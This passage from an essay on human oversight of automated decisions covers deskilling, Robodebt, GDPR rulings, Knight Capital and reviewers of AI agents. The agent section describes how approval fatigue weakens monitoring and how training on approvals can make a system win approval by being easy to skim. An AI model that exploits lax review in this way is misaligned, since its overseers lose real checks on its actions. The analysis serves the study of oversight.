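Bainbridge thought the most serious irony of automation was that the company installed the machine because it did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. The operator can judge only whether the machine's decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the job because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgement when the operator and the machine disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible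 task".

She proposed several remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Machines should fail obviously, because an automatic controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can contain it. If operators must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow, even if they are less efficient. Each remedy gives up some of the savings from automation. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

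A claims reviewer, unlike a plant operator, has to act on a new case every few minutes, so the half-hour limit on attention may not apply to her. She would still lose skill and still have to check a system that makes better decisions than she does, and both would reduce the share of errors she catches.

### Do people lose their skill?

Some of the few direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Researchers can count how often doctors find an adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous, when the software is off.

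A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the study as the only direct evidence of deskilling that its search had found.

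Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The doctors may have missed more growths because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

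| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced group's final figure looks higher, but the difference almost disappears when the researchers account for which doctor did each examination.

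The trial does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The software also made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, and may have started to expect its help. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a real possibility, but its size is still unknown.

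### Forty-one policies

Governments often treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard when they use algorithms. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human review. They were 23 laws or bills, 8 sets of official guidance and 10 documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He identified three forms of oversight in them.

| What the document asks for | Number | Green's main objection |
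|---|---|---|
| No important decision made solely by software, or safeguards when one is | 20 | A token human step is enough to avoid the rule |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People tend to override the wrong recommendations |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | None defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

The documents in the last group usually call for a reviewer who can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice. Green examines each of these qualities, noting that judges already have the power to disagree. In experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

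The evidence on explanations has since become more mixed. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, but in their 2026 analysis people gained more from AI when it provided explanations. They call this result exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Better average performance also does not show that people caught more of the AI's errors.

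Green thinks some official guidance misses the problem when it treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. If the insurer told its reviewer to override more often, and she doubled the rates at which she corrects and adds errors, she would correct 30 and add 38, leaving 58 errors. Claimants would be worse off, even though she would look more independent.

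Green's other main finding, which follows from this, is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool but relied on judges to use discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it is useless if it isn't allowed to change any.

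Officials can also describe the same system in two ways. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When people objected, the service called it a "second opinion" for staff to review. Praising the algorithm's precision justifies buying it, while calling it a second opinion makes the staff answerable for its results.

### The moral crumple zone

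The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

In the best-known example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

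The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The board gave Vasquez's distraction as the immediate cause. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures, including its failure to guard against driver complacency, as contributing causes.

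In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was at fault, since anyone in her seat would have known not to watch a phone. The case still fits Elish's description because the consequences fell so unevenly. Vasquez could brake, but she had no say over the software, the emergency braking or the size of the crew. The people who made those decisions had given her a job that Bainbridge had said 35 years earlier people cannot do well for long. A prosecutor can also prove much more easily that one driver looked away than that a series of engineering and staffing decisions were a crime.

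Green finds a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers who trusted such matches made a serious mistake, but the chief and the companies had decided to give officers those matches.

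### Testing the reviewer first

Green wants a public agency to justify each algorithm in two stages before using it. He does not want governments to let algorithms run unsupervised or to ban all of them.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first explain in writing why the system is suitable. Some uses, including police facial recognition, would be forbidden however accurate the system was. For other uses, the case for an algorithm is weaker if the decision requires judgement about individual circumstances or if nobody has shown that the algorithm is reliable. If people are going to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can. It might test this oversight with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the system, and monitor the officials' overrides after adoption.

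The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

If the insurer had run such a test on claims whose correct outcome it knew, it would have found 54 errors with the reviewer and 50 without her. It could then have changed her task or improved the software, and it would have had no excuse for advertising her as a safeguard. Green's proposal also places responsibility on the leaders who choose the system, who have much more authority over it than the reviewer does.

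The tests would have limits. Volunteers in an afternoon experiment are probably more alert than an official in her third year of approving the same kind of case, so the later monitoring matters. Many public decisions have no agreed correct answer to test against. The agency that wants the system would also write the report, and councillors may not have the expertise to challenge it. Private firms like the insurer have no council to review their reports, so someone would have to decide who does.

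### Overseeing AI agents

The reviewers discussed so far mostly judge a single output, such as a score or a match. A person overseeing an AI agent may have to judge a plan, the tools the agent chooses, the instructions it gives those tools and a stream of text about its reasons. She is usually also the user, trying to get her own work done.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to this situation and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". After an agent has made many harmless requests for permission, the user stops reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Since the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at it and becomes less able to recognise a mistake. They cite research on experienced programmers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do,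 and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Automated optimisation systems add a problem that Bainbridge's plants did not have, because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate them. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training can favour that kind of output, which makes the next user even less careful. Even if nobody intends it, the system can then get more approvals because its users check less, just as a feed can raise its score by changing its user's tastes.

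The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. It includes reviews of students who relied on chatbots, an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and programmers' own accounts of boredom. Mitchell and colleagues report no study that tracked whether people who oversee agents caught fewer errors over time. The colonoscopy results suggest that the effect could be large or hard to detect.

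They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Others might object that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that no agent will be free of failures. In the insurer's case, if the software made only 5 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer would correct one or two of them and wrongly change about 20 correct decisions. This suggests that better software weakens the case for reviewing every decision, but not for reviewing the few where an error would be disastrous.

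Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds. They took most of the ideas from earlier research and did not test them on people overseeing agents.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The user records her own view before seeing the agent's | Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, though users may dislike it |
| Choosing what needs approval | The agent asks only about consequential actions, or presents related ones together | Indirect: people and AI did better with separate sub-tasks in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues |
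| Monitoring the reviewer | Managers track review times and plant known errors | Some of the measures are new proposals |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, according to Green |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Vigilance studies show that attention fades, but do not set a schedule for this work |
| Role design | The person who approves an action does not benefit from it | Mainly an argument about incentives |

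Friction has the best experimental support, but a reviewer who reaches her own view of every claim has done the work that the insurer bought the software to save. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. Requiring approval only for dangerous actions would reduce the reviewer's work, but someone then has to predict which actions are dangerous, and an agent can do things its developers did not expect.

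Planting errors would show what share of mistakes a reviewer catches, a figure most organisations lack. If the insurer slipped 40 known mistakes into a month of claims and the reviewer caught 12, it would know that she catches about 30%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff instead of protecting them. Bainbridge worried that operators who see a machine fail more often will stop trusting it. The insurer could reduce this loss of trust by telling the reviewer afterwards which errors it had planted.

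The insurer would also have to act on the test result. A record of that result, like a developer's logged warnings, could help a claimant in court, so an insurer that mainly wants a signature on each decision has a reason never to run the test.

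## Who has decided when a public body automates?

The insurer's reviewer signs every decision, so a claimant has someone to ask about it. A government agency's software, however, can send a citizen a letter that no official has read. If the letter is wrong, a court may have to rule on whether the agency made a decision.

### The tax office's letter

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,788, about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and an official in Hobart, Ian Celantano, took on the request. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Celantano spoke to Pintarich and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that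 included interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

The tax office later told Pintarich that it had issued the letter by mistake and that he still owed most of the interest. He went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again.

All three appeal judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but two of them still ruled against him. In their view, a decision to cancel interest requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and to express it outwardly. Celantano had agreed to a payment date but had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. Nobody else had reached one either, so the letter expressed a conclusion that no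 one had reached. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a mismatch was unlikely to happen very often.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. Celantano had the authority to decide, had the request before him, and had deliberately produced a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without reading it. He thought an agency should not be able to disown what it has sent by pointing to what its officer was thinking. He would have asked whether sending the letter was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the outside world would take it for a decision. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since departments already used software to make decisions in bulk, and wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

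The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Pintarich may have lost partly because of how he framed his case. The appeal judges had asked whether he wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or a promise the tax office could not go back on once he had relied on it. When he applied to do so, they ruled that it was too late, because the office would have run its case differently at trial. Moffatt, who had relied on a chatbot's mistake about a much smaller sum, won his case against Air Canada without having to show that anyone at the airline had made a decision.

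Kerr's view clearly protects someone in Pintarich's position better than the majority's does, but the comparison is harder when a letter demands money. Suppose software sends a woman a demand for A$5,000 that no official has considered. On the majority's reasoning there may be no decision, which could help her if the debt depends on one. But one of the main routes to judicial review in Australia also requires a decision, so she might have nothing to challenge while the agency went on collecting. On Kerr's reasoning she could challenge the demand, though it might keep its practical effect until a court set it aside.

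Kerr's view is probably also safer for people who get official demands, since most of them pay or dispute the demand and few would think to ask whether an official had a mental process. Parliament can also settle the matter in advance. Kerr cited a 2011 statute on business names under which a computer program's decisions count as the agency's own. But neither view requires anyone to check a demand before it goes out.

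### Dividing by 26

By the time of the *Pintarich* judgment, Australia's welfare agency had been sending such demands for almost three years. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they failed to.

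The following example uses invented figures and a simplified benefit rule. A student receives A$500 a fortnight from July to December and correctly reports that she earns nothing. In January she starts a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight until the tax year ends in June.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
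| Benefit per fortnight | A$500 | None |
| Earnings the software assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Her income for the year is A$26,000, and 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000, so the software infers that she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight of the first half. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, she should apparently have received A$425 less each time:

(1,000 − 150) × 0.50 × 13 = A$5,525

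She owes nothing, but to prove it she has to show that she had no earnings in those months, and she has no payslips for months when she had no job. The scheme also went back to the tax year 2010–11, so some people needed records that were several years old.

Her case is typical of those that averaging was likely to get wrong. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the later public inquiry points out that the method assumed steady earnings all year. Many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, and for students the academic year does not match the tax year.

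Before the automated scheme, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the inquiry's account of the earlier reviews, in which staff examined about 20,000 files a year by hand. By late 2016, LSJ reports, the automated scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

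Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That is an average of at most about A$4,300 each. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government eventually cancelled the debts based on income averaging and promised to repay what it had collected.

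Robodebt's averaging rule was not an optimisation system, because it did not predict, learn or choose between alternatives. It would rank near the bottom of Crook's scale for learning and flexibility, and it fits Samuel's description of a machine, since nothing came out that people had not put in. A feed has far more operational agency. The rule still displaced human judgement, because the government agency treated its result as true unless the citizen could disprove it, and no official had to look at a payslip first. A system's power over people therefore depends heavily on what an institution does with its output, and only partly on how capable the system is.

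Requiring a human to make each decision would not have been enough to prevent the student's false debt, because an official who divided the student's income by 26 would have calculated the same amount.

### Who knew

A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry also made findings about individual officials, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises.

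The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy. DSS had advised that using averaging in this way was unlawful. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it. The inquiry found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, knew about both and played a central part in choosing the proposal's wording.

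By the end of 2016 the public was complaining about inaccurate debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. DSS had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The royal commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. DSS later gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice along with new advice that supported the scheme, and said the earlier advice had concerned a different proposal. The royal commission found that this claim was false and that Wilson knew it was. It also found that the new advice was wrong and came from a lawyer under pressure.

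In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. It continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

Matthias's argument about learning machines does not apply here, because anyone could have predicted what dividing by 26 would do, and government lawyers had warned of the legal problem before the first notice went out. Many people met the conditions for responsibility, but they were hard to find from outside. A person with a false debt dealt with a website and a letter, while the people who knew about the legal advice worked several levels above anyone she could telephone.

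### What happened to the officials

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which began investigating 21 months later, in April 2025. In March 2026, it reported that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

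It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. They included Kathryn Campbell, who had run DHS, and Scott Morrison, who as minister had authorised work on the proposal in February 2015 and later became prime minister. These findings cover only corruption as the statute defines it, not whether the four used good judgement.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The Commission makes findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors cannot legally use key admissions made during the investigation. The Commission concluded that the remaining evidence was too weak to refer either of them to prosecutors.

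The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recognised that officials could easily avoid accountability by leaving their jobs. One of its 57 recommendations was to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads, and to allow disciplinary declarations against former staff.

Its recommendations on automation call for a clear way to seek review, plain explanations on departments' websites, published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. They do not ask for an official to approve each decision. Other recommendations concern what ministers see. For instance, a budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations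 on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to put their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

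The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having software recommend and a person decide. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions, and Workday made a similar argument when Mobley sued it.

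The EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself is a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation, and the bank could not give a proper one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

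As Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. If a bank rejects 98% of applicants with low scores, the score clearly determines the decision. At 60%, it is uncertain whether it does, and applicants cannot find out the percentage. The EDPS, while disclaiming any legal interpretation, suggests presuming that a system is automated wherever staff rely heavily on it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on who went to a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the tool's assessment.

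Under the SCHUFA judgment, national law that authorises automated decisions must also include safeguards separate from human review, namely appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to correct inaccuracies. Dividing a student's income by 26 would not meet this requirement, no matter how many officials approved the result.

### Britain and the proposed reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its general ban on significant, solely automated decisions with permission to automate, subject to safeguards. People must receive information about such a decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and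 ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. The wording makes it harder for an agency to rely on an official's token signature, but the rules let it automate first and involve a person only when someone complains.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to redraft Article 22 as a list of the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would settle a dispute about what "necessary" means in that exception, largely in favour of companies. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026.

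### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many that assess people for public benefits or credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
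- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system remotely identifies someone from their face or other biometric data, at least two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

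These duties were to apply from August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

The list is more realistic than simply requiring a human in the process, since it names automation bias and requires a power to stop the system. But reviewers can be aware of the bias without resisting it, and they often defer to the system even after training. The Act also probably would not have covered Robodebt. Its definition of AI requires that a system infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it can cover a rule as simple as averaging.

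### Judgement or blame

Jake Goldenfein, a legal scholar, doubts that lawmakers know what they want an overseer for. He argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) that studies consistently find that oversight does not improve a system's performance, does not put people in charge of the automation, and improperly places responsibility on them. "Consistently" is too strong, because child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did well when their software displayed wrong scores. But the evidence for oversight is poor enough that it is fair to ask what the overseer is for.

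He answers it by separating three legal roles that people usually discuss as one: the final decision-maker, the system operator and the supply chain input. Each role puts the overseer in a different relationship with the organisation that controls the system, and gives managers a different way to balance legal compliance, efficiency and exposure to liability.

The first two roles roughly match the rules above. The final decision-maker, a person whose own conclusion makes the result a decision, is central to both Article 22 and the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning. In Pintarich's case, this requirement did not ensure that anyone made a judgement before the letter went out. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest by then, so the letter did not bind the tax office. Article 14 is closer to the role of system operator, someone who watches a system that others designed and can stop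 it. If the operator fails to stop it, she looks like an obvious person to blame, because she is a named employee who had the training, the authority and the stop button.

Neither role would have done much against Robodebt. A final decision-maker instructed to apply averaging would have confirmed that the arithmetic was correct, for example that $26,000 a year averages to $1,000 a fortnight. An operator would have seen the software working as the department had designed it. Unless someone had told her about the legal advice from DSS, she would have had little reason to think the design was unlawful.

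Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals did exercise judgement. They repeatedly rejected averaging while the scheme was running, Community Legal Centres Australia notes. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. The right to contest a decision, which European and British law both protect, has the same weakness when the rule itself is at fault. The royal commission therefore recommended that the agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases raising significant legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings. It also wanted front-line staff to have a better way to tell managers what was going wrong. The lack of such a channel creates an accountability sink.

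The SCHUFA ruling is useful for a similar reason. It gives applicants a claim to information about how the score works, and an outsider who knows the method can challenge it, though the ruling does little to make a bank clerk think harder. Rules of this kind secure human judgement of the system rather than of each case, which may be the most that a public body can manage at scale. If an official had needed two hours to obtain and read the payslips for each Robodebt notice, 20,000 notices a week would have taken 40,000 hours, the work of more than 1,000 full-time staff. One official could have checked a few hundred cases in a few months during the 2015 pilot, which would have shown how often the average was wrong before the department sent the rest of the notices.

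## Can people control systems that act faster than they can review?

Officials had more than four years to check a sample of Robodebt debts and stop the scheme. A firm that trades shares by software may have only minutes to intervene, so stock-market regulators had to deal with speed long before anyone used AI agents.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. According to the US market regulator's findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July 2012. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had once counted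 the shares traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete, but engineers moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code without it.

On 1 August a new type of order set off the old code. From 8:01 a.m. Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. While the router was still trading, engineers looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way.

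Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million, more than $10 million a minute, and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

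Senior staff noticed when the market opened that a large position was building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring program sounded no alarm, did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded its limit. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, so nobody could have enforced the limit by watching a screen.

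The cause was an ordinary programming error in software that did not learn from data. The error did so much damage because the router could commit the firm's money faster than anyone could understand what it was doing. Unlike Wiener's operator, Knight's staff knew that something was wrong, but they had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it.

### Limits that software enforces

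The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 to prevent such accidents at brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before sending an order, the broker's systems must check it and block it if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that is out of line, or seems to duplicate another order. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the final text in the Federal Register, puts these checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A hedge fund that trades through the broker's connection therefore cannot loosen them to trade faster.

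The rule also makes the broker responsible for the controls on orders sent under its identifier, whether they come from its own traders or a customer's software, and requires its chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC therefore does not need to decide whether the software was more like a tool or an employee. People can still take their time deciding how much the firm can afford to lose, and software then applies that limit to every order.

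Exchanges also halt trading when prices move too far, whoever is causing it. Shares of most large US companies normally cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. When the best bid reaches the upper limit, or the best offer reaches the lower one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel it, or trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Operating Committee, which runs the scheme, records 97,195 of these 15-second warnings and 10,763 pauses in 2025, so traders resolved about eight in nine warnings without a pause. There were 22% more pauses than in 2024.

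According to National Law Review's *Trading Halts and Other Trading Restrictions*, a drop of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index normally halts trading across the whole market for 15 minutes, and a drop of 20% ends trading for the day.

### Do the market controls work?

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering whether the router might malfunction. The chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied, and had not noticed the difference. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that Knight settled the SEC's case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

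An automatic limit would probably have prevented most of the loss, so the case supports the idea behind the rule. But it also shows that a firm can wrongly believe it has such limits, even though it has the most to lose from being wrong. Examiners have continued to find similar weaknesses. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, lists firms that set unreasonable limits and others that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. The rule's successes are hard to count because blocked orders rarely become news.

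Economists have studied trading halts more closely. They cannot simply compare shares that paused with shares that did not, because pauses happen when prices are already unstable. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) avoids this problem by using the rules of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which sets its thresholds in yen. If the threshold is 30 yen for all shares priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, trading in a 1,000-yen share pauses after a 3% move, but trading in a 1,450-yen share pauses after a move of about 2%, so the same news can pause trading in one and not the other.

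A study of the 500 most valuable companies on one exchange between 2014 and 2021 found that pauses in trading made prices less volatile afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, because traders used the time to place orders against the price movement. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when investors probably need it most.

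The American evidence is mixed. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), as cited by Kasahara and Yamada, found that pauses on Nasdaq increased volatility after trading resumed. Other researchers have found that traders sometimes rush to trade before an expected halt, which can trigger it. But Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price swings were rarer under the US scheme than before there were any limits on individual shares. The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that prices steadied after the four market-wide halts of March 2020, but this is a trade body's study of four events in one month.

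All of these studies measure how prices behave, which is only indirectly related to runaway software. Knight traded 154 stocks on 1 August. Only 37 of them moved by over 10% in price while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. A halt based on prices might have left much of Knight's trading unaffected, while a limit on its own position would have applied to all of it.

### Fifty agents and one reviewer

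Suppose a company runs 50 AI agents, each taking 100 actions an hour, and a person needs one minute to review an action. The agents take 5,000 actions an hour, which require 5,000 minutes of review, so the company needs 84 people working without breaks. If it hires one reviewer and makes the agents wait for her approval, all 50 together can take only 60 actions an hour, or just over one each.

Instead of checking all 5,000 actions, a reviewer could check a random 1%, which is 50 actions and takes 50 minutes. She would then have a 99% chance of missing a single harmful action, even if she caught every problem in the actions she read.

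Sampling works better against a mistake that the agents keep making. If they make it *n* times, the chance that she sees it at least once is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

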